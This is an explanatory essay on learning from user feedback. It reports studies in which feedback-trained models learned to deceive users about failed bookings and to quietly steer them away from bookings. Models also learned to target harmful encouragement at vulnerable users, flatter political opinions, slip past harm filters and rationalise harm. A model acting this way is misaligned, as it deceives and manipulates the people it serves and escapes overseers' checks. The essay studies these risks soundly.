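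Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect their findings to hold for training as well, but they tested only revisions. A model that can use a complaint to repair an answer won't necessarily learn from it how to answer the next user. Human judges wouldn't easily settle the matter either. The team found that people struggled to compare long answers on unfamiliar subjects. The users who complained would have known best which revision they wanted, but neither team could ask them.

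## When the assistant shapes the feedback it learns from

An assistant's response can change what a user wants as well as reveal it. The assistant can calm someone down, lead them to believe something new about their landlord, or talk them out of a plan before they type "thanks" or press a feedback button. The reward then comes from a person the assistant has already influenced, and training reinforces whatever influence led to approval.

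Suppose the user with the broken boiler asks the assistant to email the landlord and arrange a repair this week. Any of these outcomes could earn a thumbs-up:

- The assistant satisfies the user's preference. It sends the email, and the landlord agrees to a repair on Thursday.
- The assistant misleads the user about the result. The email bounces, but the assistant reports that the landlord has received it.
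- The assistant changes the user's preference. It persuades the user that a cold flat isn't worth a quarrel, and the user stops asking for a repair.

A record of the bounced email would expose the false report. But even a complete record wouldn't show whether the persuasion was good or bad. The user may have taken wise advice, or may have given up a legal right after a pleasant chat.

An assistant can also win undeserved approval through its manner alone. Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar found that people trusted a chatbot more when it was more conversational, even when its information was badly wrong (reported in McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*).

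The next log then comes from users whom the assistant has changed, and perhaps from a different mix of users. Suppose 60 out of 100 users prefer agreeable answers to blunt ones. After the developer releases a more agreeable version, 75% do. The assistant may have changed the preferences of 15 users, or 20 of the 40 who preferred blunt answers may have left, leaving 60 out of 80. Either way, the developer sees a larger share of users preferring agreeable answers, and training on their feedback would make the next version even more agreeable. The developer would have to follow individual users over time to find out which had happened.

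### Training on simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested what a model would learn from users who approve of bad responses. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, and used language models to play the users. In each round, the model talked to these simulated users, who rated its responses, and the researchers then trained it on the highest-rated and lowest-rated conversations. They repeated this until the ratings stopped rising. They trained the model with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from individual examples labeled good or bad, so it can use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings without paired comparisons.

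The conversations lasted one or two exchanges and began from about 128,000 different prompts, in four kinds of setting.

| Setting | Simulated user | What tended to earn approval | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Strongly wants to do something harmful | Support for the wish | To encourage it |
| Booking | Asks for a booking, but the booking tool fails | Not hearing about the failure | To report a success, or to discourage the booking |
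| Advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful | A good experience after trying it | To leave out the risks |
| Politics | Asks a question that reveals an opinion | Agreement | To agree, however extreme the opinion |

Before training, the model rarely behaved badly, except sometimes in the advice setting, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. The researchers saw the same pattern in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

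In the therapy setting, not every user would realistically reward harmful encouragement, so Williams and colleagues split the users into two groups. The background information for the vulnerable group suggested that they were easily led or too dependent on the chatbot, while the other group seemed independent and gave more sensible feedback. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage their harmful wishes and give everyone else appropriate advice. It also learned this when the background information did not describe the vulnerable users as gullible.

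An invented example shows why training favours harmful encouragement aimed only at vulnerable users. Suppose such encouragement raises approval from 30% to 90% among the 2% of users who are vulnerable, but lowers it from 80% to 20% among everyone else. Giving everyone good advice yields 79% approval overall. Encouraging everyone would cut that to 21.4%, while encouraging only the vulnerable users would raise it to 80.2%. The gain is small, but a policy that can tell the groups apart gets it without losing approval from everyone else. A reviewer who read 50 random conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing no vulnerable users.

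Paid annotators are harder to target in this way. A model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its response, so it can exploit only weaknesses that many annotators share. But a conversation with a user may reveal that they are lonely, desperate or eager to please, and the same user then supplies the reward.

### Why the safeguards did little

Williams and colleagues added safety training to every round, using public datasets of helpful and harmless behaviour. Even when these made up 75% of the training data, harmful behaviour fell only slightly in the therapy setting. The models did better on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, though, so a developer who relied on those tests might have concluded that the safety training had worked. Without the extra safety data, the tests often failed to distinguish the harmful models from the original one, and they showed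 no difference when only 2% of users were vulnerable.

The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before they were used as good examples. They tried a general instruction, a written set of principles and a five-point scale of harm, and one version used the rejected conversations as bad examples. Filtering often helped, but no version was consistently best. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from falsely reporting success, but the model learned to talk users out of booking. This can sound like friendly advice, so it is harder for users and filters to catch.

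In the therapy and politics settings, the model became harmful even though the filter recognised most of the harmful responses. Removing the worst examples was not enough, because the model learned from borderline conversations that the filter allowed and then behaved more harmfully than it had in them.

The model's written reasoning was no better as a warning. When the researchers asked one of the trained models to reason before answering, it almost always justified harmful responses as being good for the user, although its training had involved no written reasoning. Williams and colleagues caution that such reasoning may not reflect how the model reaches its answer.

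The experiment's main limitation is that the researchers built the flawed approval into the simulated users. The results show what a model can learn from people who approve in this way, but not how many such people exist or how reliably they would approve. Williams and colleagues admit that the advice setting was unrealistic, because harmful choices led to good experiences. Real people may also give less obvious clues to their vulnerability than a short character description does. The experiment provides little evidence about slow manipulation over a long relationship, because training on conversations of up to ten steps was too unstable.

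Williams and colleagues did not test real users, which would have been expensive and ethically difficult. They instead cite a study by Wen and colleagues (2024) with human annotators, in which RLHF led models to mislead people about whether answers to factual and programming questions were correct.

A later test used a more realistic source of reward. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, took a reward model trained on comparisons to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses. They wrote 360 prompts meant to get a model to distort a user's beliefs or take over the user's decisions, and sampled 32 responses to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5. The reward model sometimes scored the more harmful responses higher. These prompts were artificial too, but nobody had instructed the reward model to approve of bad behaviour.

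### Which version of the user should count

Even a developer who could read users' minds would have to decide whose approval matters when those minds change. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extend the usual mathematics of reinforcement learning to include this choice. They write the reward as

R_θ(s, a, s′)

where a is the assistant's action, s the situation before it and s′ the situation after it. The new symbol, θ, stands for the user's state of mind, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. An action can change θ, so the same conversation may be worth different amounts to the same person at different times.

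In their main example, an assistant can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob. Bob doesn't want this, and rates the first time at −100. But seeing the material turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates each later time at +100. If Bob sees nothing of the kind, he stays as he is and the score is 0. Over H steps, his ratings at the time add up to

−100 + 100 · (H − 1) = 100 · (H − 2)

The total is positive whenever there are more than two steps. An assistant that maximises Bob's satisfaction at each moment would therefore accept his initial displeasure to make him easier to please.

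Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers to the question of who should judge. The table applies them to three steps of conspiracy theories.

| Who judges | Score | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is at each step | 100 | It pays to change Bob into someone easier to please. |
| Bob as he is at the end | 300 | Influence pays even if there is only one step. |
| Bob as he was at the start | −300 | If Bob started as a conspiracy theorist, the assistant would try to keep him one. |
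| Bob as he would have become without the assistant | −300 | The assistant can't aim to help Bob develop beyond that point. |
| Bob at each step, with any influence on him forbidden | Not allowed | The assistant may be able to do almost nothing. |
| Bob at each step, looking only one step ahead | −100 at the first step | Influence that pays immediately is still rewarded. |
| A version of Bob chosen by the designer | −300 or 300 | The designer must decide which Bob is right. |
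| Every possible Bob, compared with having no assistant | Not allowed | One objecting version is enough to block an action. |

Standard RLHF comes closest to letting the final Bob judge, because annotators compare responses after reading them. A thumbs-up has the same problem, since users give it only after the response has affected them. Recommender systems that maximise clicks over time are closer to letting Bob judge at each step.

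Using Bob's original wishes can also change him for the worse, though it seems safer. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. An assistant that served this ambition would encourage him to write. Once he was a poet he would hate it, rating each further step at −10, but the assistant would keep encouraging him because his earlier self had wanted it. Retraining on fresh feedback wouldn't necessarily help either. If Bob has become a conspiracy theorist, he will ask for more conspiracy theories.

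Planning over a shorter period removes some incentives to influence people but introduces others. An assistant that looks only one step ahead has no incentive to accept Bob's initial −100. But it might choose clickbait, which gets an immediate click and makes the user trust later recommendations less. A system that plans further ahead can account for that loss of trust, which was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. However, such a system can also find slower ways to change its users.

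The last rule in the table allows influence only if every version of the person would rate the result at least as highly as having no assistant. Among the policies that pass, the developer chooses one that can't be improved for any version without making another worse off. This rule would permit some good advice, but in Bob's case the only acceptable policy is to do nothing. Carroll and colleagues suggest that when a system has no clearly good actions available, its developers should consider whether to build it.

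These examples prove that each rule can fail, but they don't show how often it would fail in practice. They also assume that the developer knows every version of the user and how one turns into another. Carroll and colleagues argue that this assumption strengthens the result, because the problem remains even when the developer knows everything about the user's preferences.

### What agreement does to people

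Experiments with people can show whether one conversation changes their judgement and whether they like the chatbot that changed it. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Other readers had judged every poster to be at fault, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average.

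The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma from the forum and read a response that either supported or criticised them. One of the two also varied how warm and human the response sounded, and the other varied whether participants thought it came from a person or an AI. In the third experiment, participants recalled a real conflict and discussed it with a supportive or a critical chatbot over eight turns. The table shows the estimated effect of supportive responses compared with critical ones, on seven-point scales.

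| | Imagined, varied tone | Imagined, varied source | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Willingness to use the adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

A single supportive conversation made people surer of themselves and less willing to apologise or put things right, yet they rated it more highly. In letters to the other person, 75% of participants apologised or admitted fault after critical responses, compared with 50% after supportive ones. A warmer tone did not significantly change how people judged the conflict. Nor did being told that the advice came from an AI, although people trusted it less.

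The effects in the live chats, which come closest to ordinary use, were smaller and are harder to interpret as harm. In the imagined dilemmas, Reddit users had agreed that the person was wrong, but nobody had judged the participants' own conflicts. The 2025 version of *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* explains that the researchers looked for ambiguous conflicts with fairly low stakes, so some participants who felt more in the right may well have been justified.

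The experiments also had no neutral condition, because the researchers found that people often took neutral responses as support. The gap could therefore come partly from criticism making people doubt themselves. Separate experiments on political attitudes did include a control condition, in which the chatbot talked about owning dogs and cats. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* takes its title from their main result.

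The word "dependence" in Cheng and colleagues' title also calls for caution. They asked people after one session whether they would use the adviser again, but did not check whether anyone did or whether it replaced other sources of advice. Someone can want to return to a pleasant adviser and still be able to manage without one. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI chatbots* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of robots and chatbots, which concluded that people can form meaningful bonds with them, but that the studies did not establish true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction.

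Braeden Hall and William Hart (2026, *Computers in Human Behavior*) had 438 participants each discuss a relationship problem of their own with a supportive, critical or ordinary chatbot. Lee (2026), in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (roughly, "It is people who choose AI that agrees"), reports that participants enjoyed the supportive chatbot more than the critical one and were keener to use it again. Those who talked to the critical chatbot felt they had learned more, wrote longer messages and explained their thoughts in more depth. The ordinary chatbot had much the same effects as the supportive one.

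Training on enjoyment or return visits would therefore favour the supportive chatbot, while training on the length of users' messages would favour the challenging one. None of these signals directly measures whether people handled their relationships better. Longer messages may show more careful thought, as Hall and Hart suggest, but people also write more when they have to defend themselves.

### How users rate conversations that may harm them

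Sharma and colleagues, a team of four including two Anthropic researchers, looked for similar conflicts in real use of the company's assistant, Claude. They used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, so that people did not have to read users' chats. They looked for conversations that could lead users to believe something false, adopt moral judgements that weren't their own, or act against their own values. They call this disempowerment potential, because a transcript rarely shows what someone truly values or what they did afterwards.

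Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. But at that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily. Moderate or severe risk of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in fewer than 1% of those about software. The assistant usually contributed, often at the user's request, by endorsing the user's existing suspicions or beliefs, or by writing personal messages for the user to send unchanged.

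To see whether users liked such conversations, the researchers turned to more than 500,000 that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of harm had a higher share of positive ratings than average. When there were signs that harm had actually occurred, the ratings depended on its kind:

- Users who appeared to have adopted false beliefs gave more positive ratings than average.
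- Users who appeared to have acted against their values, or made judgements that weren't their own, gave far fewer.

Some of the second group had sent messages the assistant drafted and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Approval therefore seems to drop only when users notice the harm, which is the same weakness as when users reward a confident answer they cannot check. But this contrast is partly a result of the method, because Sharma and colleagues identified harmful actions by looking for expressions of regret, and people who express regret are unlikely to press thumbs-up.

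The higher ratings don't show that users preferred the harmful part of a conversation either. Each rating covered a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful response. People who rate conversations also differ from those who don't. The classifications are uncertain too. More than 95% were within one level of a human's label, but the scale had only four levels (none, mild, moderate and severe), so a classifier that always chose "mild" would be within one level of every human label except "severe".

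The share of rated conversations with disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025. New versions of Claude came out at about that time, but the rise was gradual. It may reflect the loop, but Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether the assistant had changed, users had become more willing to confide in it, or different people had started giving ratings. For example, as models made fewer simple mistakes, people may have stopped complaining about them, leaving personal conversations as a larger share of the ratings.

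### Influence that people welcome

An assistant doesn't have to leave people unchanged, since teachers, therapists and good friends all change what people believe and want. Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story with the same numbers can make the influence in Bob's example seem desirable. Suppose Bob hates the idea of running and rates his first run at −100, but then comes to love it and rates every later run at +100. Many people would be glad that someone had talked him into it. Telling the running coach from the conspiracy theorist therefore requires a judgement about which changes are good and how they came about.

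Approval often tracks benefit. When a programmer asks for a function and it works, a thumbs-up is good evidence. Software accounted for about 40% of the Claude conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied. The low ratings after regretted messages suggest that approval can be good evidence for personal advice too, once people see the consequences. A supportive response may also be correct. Someone who has left a violent partner may need to hear that they did the right thing, and an assistant trained to withhold agreement could harm them.

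Developers can reduce agreement. Lee describes a simulation from Georgia Tech in which a single instruction not to merely agree cut the number of responses that endorsed delusions by 73.8%. Deciding when to override what users like is harder. OpenAI had good reason to withdraw its flattering version of GPT-4o despite favourable ratings, but a company that routinely ignored users' approval would be replacing their view of a good life with its own. For their imagined dilemmas, Cheng and colleagues took the standard for who was wrong from Reddit, whose users may not share the values of someone from another culture.

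Sharma and colleagues share this concern, arguing that people have to discover their own values and that even a well-meaning assistant can disempower users by imposing its own. They don't treat deference as harmful in itself, since people reasonably defer to doctors and sometimes choose to let others decide. An assistant that kept asking such people to reflect on their values could be irritating and disrespectful.

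Carroll and colleagues give the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that request and help her order fast food. Agreeing would make her earlier request useless, but refusing would override an adult's decision about what she eats. She might give the refusal a thumbs-down that evening and be grateful for it the next morning.

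## Adding information that the log lacks

The log records Alice's thumbs-down the same evening, but it won't include her gratitude the next morning unless someone asks her about it. A developer has to collect such evidence separately, either by asking users questions before or after a response or by waiting to see how things turn out. If neither is possible, the developer can still design the assistant to allow for several interpretations of its reward.

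### Asking before answering

Suppose the user with the broken boiler hasn't said how long the email should be, and the assistant thinks there is a 60% chance that they want a short one. The right length is worth 10 to the user and the wrong length 4. Writing a short email straight away is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 4 = 7.6 on average. If the assistant asks first and gets a clear answer, the email is worth 10. The question adds 2.4, so the assistant should ask it if the user loses less than that in time and effort by answering. If the assistant were already 95% sure, the question would add only 0.3.

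M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, write the value of asking question a after conversation h as

V(a | h) = E[ max E(U(y) | h, a, o) ] − max E(U(y) | h)

where o is the user's answer, y a possible response and U(y) its worth to the user. Each maximum runs over the possible responses, and the outer average covers the answers the user might give.

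The calculation changes if the user can easily correct a draft. Suppose answering a question takes the user 1 unit of effort, and fixing a draft of the wrong length takes one more message and 2 units. If the chance of a wrong length is 0.4, writing first takes 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 units on average, less than the 1 unit for asking everyone. So when a user replies "Make it shorter", the assistant may still have been right to write the draft without asking.

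*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes REVOIR, a system that makes this comparison before each reply. In tests with simulated users, REVOIR asked fewer questions when users could correct it. On household tasks, it satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions as that model. Extra reasoning time was not a substitute for weighing whether to ask, since GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions at its higher reasoning settings, even when the request was ambiguous.

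Ordinary training does little to encourage questions, because a reward model that scores each response separately tends to score an answer higher than a question. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) instead bases a response's reward on the conversation that follows. It simulates the next few turns, with GPT-4o-mini as the user, and averages the scores of the resulting conversations. The scores reflect task success and engagement, with a penalty for length to represent the user's time. A question can then receive a higher reward than an immediate answer if it leads to a better result.

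In a study of 201 people writing documents, this training raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time they spent by 10.4%. On a test with both ambiguous and clear questions, the trained model asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones, up from 16%, but also did so needlessly on 28% of the clear ones, up from 10%. One participant in the writing study complained about having to repeat information.

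M R and colleagues had a more direct measure of the benefit of asking questions, because they knew what each request left out. They took detailed descriptions of photographs, removed up to 15 details from each, and had a model rewrite the rest as an ordinary request. The assistant, Qwen3-8B, then questioned a simulated user who knew the full description. Its reward was the share of missing details it recovered. Training raised this share from 28% to 78% with the same number of questions. When they asked no questions, the trained and untrained models both recovered about 14%, so training had improved the model's questions rather than its guesses.

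Next, 76 people described pictures for the assistant to reproduce, and could stop answering its questions whenever they liked. The trained assistant's pictures were closer to the originals. People answered 2.8 questions per picture instead of 4.9 and finished in 440 seconds instead of 534, although each question was about 21 words longer. The assistant had learned what to ask better than it had learned when to stop. In simulations where it could choose how many questions to ask, it stopped too early and recovered fewer details.

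These participants could look at the target picture throughout. A question can't reveal a wish that a user forms only after seeing a draft.

Training with a simulated user can also do little to improve an assistant. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained one assistant with a language model instructed to play a user, and another with a model fine-tuned on real users' messages from WildChat. In a study with 283 people, the first assistant won only 51% of comparisons with the original assistant, while the second won 58%. A log can therefore help a developer imitate users' behavior even when it doesn't show what they want.

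### What a question costs

*Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on customer-service tasks with simulated users. In the telecom tasks, GPT-6-Astra gained 31.9 points by asking an average of 1.6 questions, while GPT-4.1 gained 5.5 points by asking 5.7. Across all the tasks, limiting models to one, two or three questions reduced the estimated burden on users by 36–73%, but preserved only 49–80% of the benefit of asking.

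The estimate of the user's burden counts each question and adds a penalty if the question is hard to read or not worth asking. To test the estimate, two annotators compared pairs of conversations with equal numbers of questions. When they saw a difference, they found the conversation with the higher estimated burden more tiring 75% of the time. Whether the questions were worth asking predicted their judgements almost as well on its own, while the length of the questions did little better than chance. A fixed penalty per question would therefore be too small for needless ones. But the annotators only read the conversations, and a person in a hurry might judge the burden differently.

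The reward has to account for the burden that questions put on users, or the assistant may ask questions to avoid work, as Cursor's Composer did. The reward also has to reflect how much information users volunteer. When Zhang and colleagues had GPT-6-Astra review each question before asking it, with a limit of one question, its score rose by 11.7 points with users who disclosed only what it asked about, but fell by 2.5 points with users who followed the original instructions, which made them more forthcoming.

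### Asking afterwards

A developer can also ask people after a conversation whether they got what they wanted. Surveying everyone would be a nuisance, but a small random sample can show what a common behaviour usually means. Suppose a developer surveys 1,000 random conversations and every user answers:

| | Satisfied | Dissatisfied | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left without replying | 420 | 180 | 600 |
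| Replied | 160 | 240 | 400 |

Of the 600 users who left without replying, 420 (70%) were satisfied, with a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. Of those who replied, 40% were satisfied. The developer can now score a departure as 0.7 and a reply as 0.4 throughout the log, instead of guessing that one means success and the other failure. The survey also shows which of the two opposite rankings is correct, because 72% of satisfied users left (420 of 580), compared with 43% of dissatisfied users (180 of 420).

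The 70% is an average, though, and leaving probably means something different after a factual question than after a talk about loneliness. If the 1,000 conversations covered 20 topics equally, each topic would have about 30 departures and a margin of error of about 16 percentage points. The figures also apply only to the version of the assistant that people were using. A new version could raise the score by driving people away, because each angry departure would still count as 0.7. The developer therefore has to repeat the survey as the assistant changes.

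Most people ignore surveys. Suppose that 30% of the satisfied users who left respond, but only 10% of the dissatisfied ones. The developer receives 126 positive answers and 18 negative ones, and concludes that 87.5% of the users who left were satisfied. Since 456 people didn't answer, the developer can only infer that the true figure is between 21%, if none of them were satisfied, and 97%, if all of them were.

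*Scalable Online Survey Framework* (2019) reports a response rate of about 0.6% for a survey inside a product. The bias grows as the response rate falls and as respondents and non-respondents differ more. Hong and Potteiger tried to measure that difference in *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings* (2026), a paper from the analytics company Dimension Labs. They had GPT-4.1 estimate satisfaction on a five-point scale from the transcripts of 8,880 customer-support conversations, 6% of which had a rating. The average estimate was 3.62 for customers who gave a rating and 2.91 for the rest. *Positivity Bias in Customer Satisfaction Ratings* (2018) similarly concluded that most people who didn't rate a chat service were probably dissatisfied.

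A model's estimates can't fully replace the missing answers, because researchers can check them only against people who responded. Hong and Potteiger found that the estimates had a correlation of 0.65 with those people's ratings. Some of the worst errors came from conversations in which the support assistant sounded polished but hadn't finished what the customer wanted. Developers also can't assume that unhappy users are always the silent ones, since Morandi and Viswanathan's simulation of thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback assumed the opposite. It is more reliable to pick some non-respondents at random and try much harder to reach them, perhaps by paying them. If nearly all of them answer, their answers can represent those of the other non-respondents.

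Surveys can also reveal that people don't want what they respond to. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues studied 806 Twitter users over two weeks. For each person, they collected the first ten tweets chosen by Twitter's ranking algorithm and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. The algorithm predicted behaviour such as replying or lingering. The researchers then asked whether the person wanted more tweets like each one.

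Overall, people slightly preferred the algorithm's choices, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they valued the political tweets it chose less than recent political tweets, by 0.18 standard deviations, and the ones it chose expressed much more anger. Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm increased the time people spent on the site. The gap between engagement and stated preference was therefore concentrated in political tweets, and a company that measured only total usage would have missed it.

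The researchers also reordered each person's roughly 20 tweets by that person's survey answers. The new selection was less angry and less partisan, mainly because it had fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side hardly changed. A platform with more tweets to choose from might find civil ones from the other side that people would welcome. But the result shows that people can knowingly ask for content that flatters their own group, so an assistant trained on survey answers could still learn to agree with its users.

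### Waiting for later outcomes

Users can also be satisfied with a response that doesn't help them. The person with the broken boiler may rate the email as excellent in a survey and then never hear back from the landlord. Asking three weeks later whether the boiler works would show whether the email helped.

By then, the developer may have replaced the assistant several times, so the evidence might be about responses that the current model no longer gives. More users would also have lost interest, so fewer would respond. The developer could instead use an earlier sign, such as whether the landlord replied within two days, but would have to check how often a reply led to a repair.

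It is also hard to tell how much the assistant contributed. A landlord's decision to make a repair also depends on money, character and the availability of a plumber. Suppose a better email raises the chance of a repair from 60% to 65%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, a developer would need to randomly assign about 1,500 users to each version and find out whether each of them got the repair.

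A conversation may also contain ten responses but lead to only one repair. If the assistant explained tenancy law, wrote two drafts and made a joke, the repair doesn't show which of these helped. Rewarding every response equally would reinforce the joke even if it didn't help. The developer could measure the effect of one response by changing it, keeping the earlier conversation the same, and comparing the outcomes, but a real conversation can continue in only one way.

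Simulation avoids this problem by letting researchers generate several continuations from the same point, as Wu and colleagues do. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) describes a way to credit a single clarifying question. The method deletes the user's answer from the conversation and measures how much this lowers the probability that a separate model assigns to the correct final answer. The separate model stays fixed during training so that the measure doesn't drift. Both methods require the researchers to know what a successful result looks like. Neither can show whether an email would get a real user's boiler repaired, because the users are simulated.

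Return visits come later than a thumbs-up, but they don't show why users came back. Milli and colleagues mention a recommender system that uses them to estimate whether its suggestions match people's deeper preferences. Suppose 40 out of 100 users return to an assistant the following week. The log would look the same whether 35 came back because the assistant's emails got results and 5 because they no longer trusted themselves to write one, or the other way round. A user who had learned to write their own emails might not return at all, and would then count as a failure.

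To distinguish benefit from dependence, a developer needs to know how people manage without the assistant, rather than how often they come back to it. The developer could ask a random group of users to stop using it for a week and see whether they manage as well as a similar group that continues. Another test could check whether the letters people write without help improve after a month of using the assistant.

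Regret is also incomplete evidence. People who regret taking advice may leave without saying so, and someone the assistant talked out of a repair may never regret it.

### Keeping the reward uncertain

Users will bring situations that nobody has checked, however much evidence a developer collects. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a system should treat its written reward as evidence of what the designer intended, not as the definition of it. In the paper's example, an engineer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests it on maps with only dirt and grass and leaves lava out of the reward, so the reward gives the robot no reason to stop when it meets lava.

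A robot that took the test maps into account would be more careful. A reward with a penalty for lava would have led to the same behaviour on those maps, so the engineer's choice gives no evidence that lava is safe. The researchers assume that designers tend to write rewards that work well in the situations they have in mind. They express this with a version of the Boltzmann formula:

P(written reward | intended reward) ∝ exp(κ · V)

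Here V is the average intended reward that the system would earn in those situations if it followed the written reward, and κ measures how reliably the designer chooses a good written reward. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible intended reward.

Suppose a developer rewards an assistant for earning thanks, after testing it only on recipes and work emails. In those tests, helping users and pleasing them led to the same responses, so the developer could have intended either. The user with the broken boiler now asks the assistant to approve a plan to stop paying rent. The two intended rewards might score its options like this:

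| Response | "Please the user" | "Help the user" | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve the plan | 10 | −2 | 4 | −2 |
| Explain the legal risks | 3 | 4 | 3.5 | 3 |

If both intentions are equally likely, approving the plan has the highest average reward. But maximising the average ignores the uncertainty, because it is the same as following a single averaged reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead choose the option with the best worst case, which here is explaining the risks.

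The worst case also depends on where each scale starts. Adding 10 to both scores under "help the user" wouldn't change what the developer wants, but the worst cases would become 8 for approving the plan and 3 for explaining the risks, which would reverse the choice. The researchers therefore measured every possible reward relative to a common reference point. The system's typical behaviour in training worked best as the reference point in their tests.

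On simulated maps, the method usually kept the robot away from lava, even when the designer had provided no way to detect it. It worked less well when the reward depended on a classifier that could recognize only dirt, grass and targets, and could mistake lava for a target. The method's caution would also make the robot avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold, and a similarly cautious assistant might give bland answers to unusual questions. The researchers suggest using the remaining uncertainty to choose questions for the designer, so that the answers help specify the reward.

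Using this method with a large language model is much harder. The robot's possible rewards were weighted sums of at most 50 features, and the method works well only if one of those sums comes close to the true reward. Nobody has a list of features that describes good conversation well enough for that. To calculate the probabilities, the developer would also have to work out how the model would behave under each reward they might have written, which could mean a separate training run for each. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up, still assumes that someone can calculate these probabilities approximately. People can also ask an assistant about anything, so it is unclear which situations the developer had in mind.

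Even estimating what one user wants requires shortcuts. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues can't list everything a user might mean by an ambiguous question, so they have a language model suggest five possibilities and score how well each fits the conversation. They avoid relying on the model's probabilities because these often change with irrelevant details such as typos and text length. Five guesses may be enough for one question, but a developer's intentions have to cover every conversation.

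Researchers working on language models have therefore developed simpler kinds of caution. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, note that a standard reward model gives a single number without a principled measure of its uncertainty. They start from a range of possible rewards r for each response and, for training with a KL penalty of weight β, derive the cautious score

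−β · log E[exp(−r / β)]

When β is 1 and the two intentions are equally likely, approving the rent plan scores −1.3 and explaining the risks scores 3.4, each close to its worst case. As β grows, each score moves towards its average.

Training several reward models is one way to get a range of rewards. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes earlier methods that use the models' average score, their lowest score, or a score that accounts for their uncertainty. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) instead subtracts a penalty that is meant to be large for responses unlike those the language model typically produces.

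These methods can reduce errors from having too little data, but they don't test the developer's interpretation of it. If several reward models are trained on hearts, they may all score a needless goodbye highly, so comparing them wouldn't reveal the error. A developer could get closer to inverse reward design by training one reward model to treat leaving as satisfaction and another to treat it as dissatisfaction. But these two models would disagree about every response that affected how many people left. A policy that acted only where they agreed would learn nothing from departures until a survey showed which interpretation was right.
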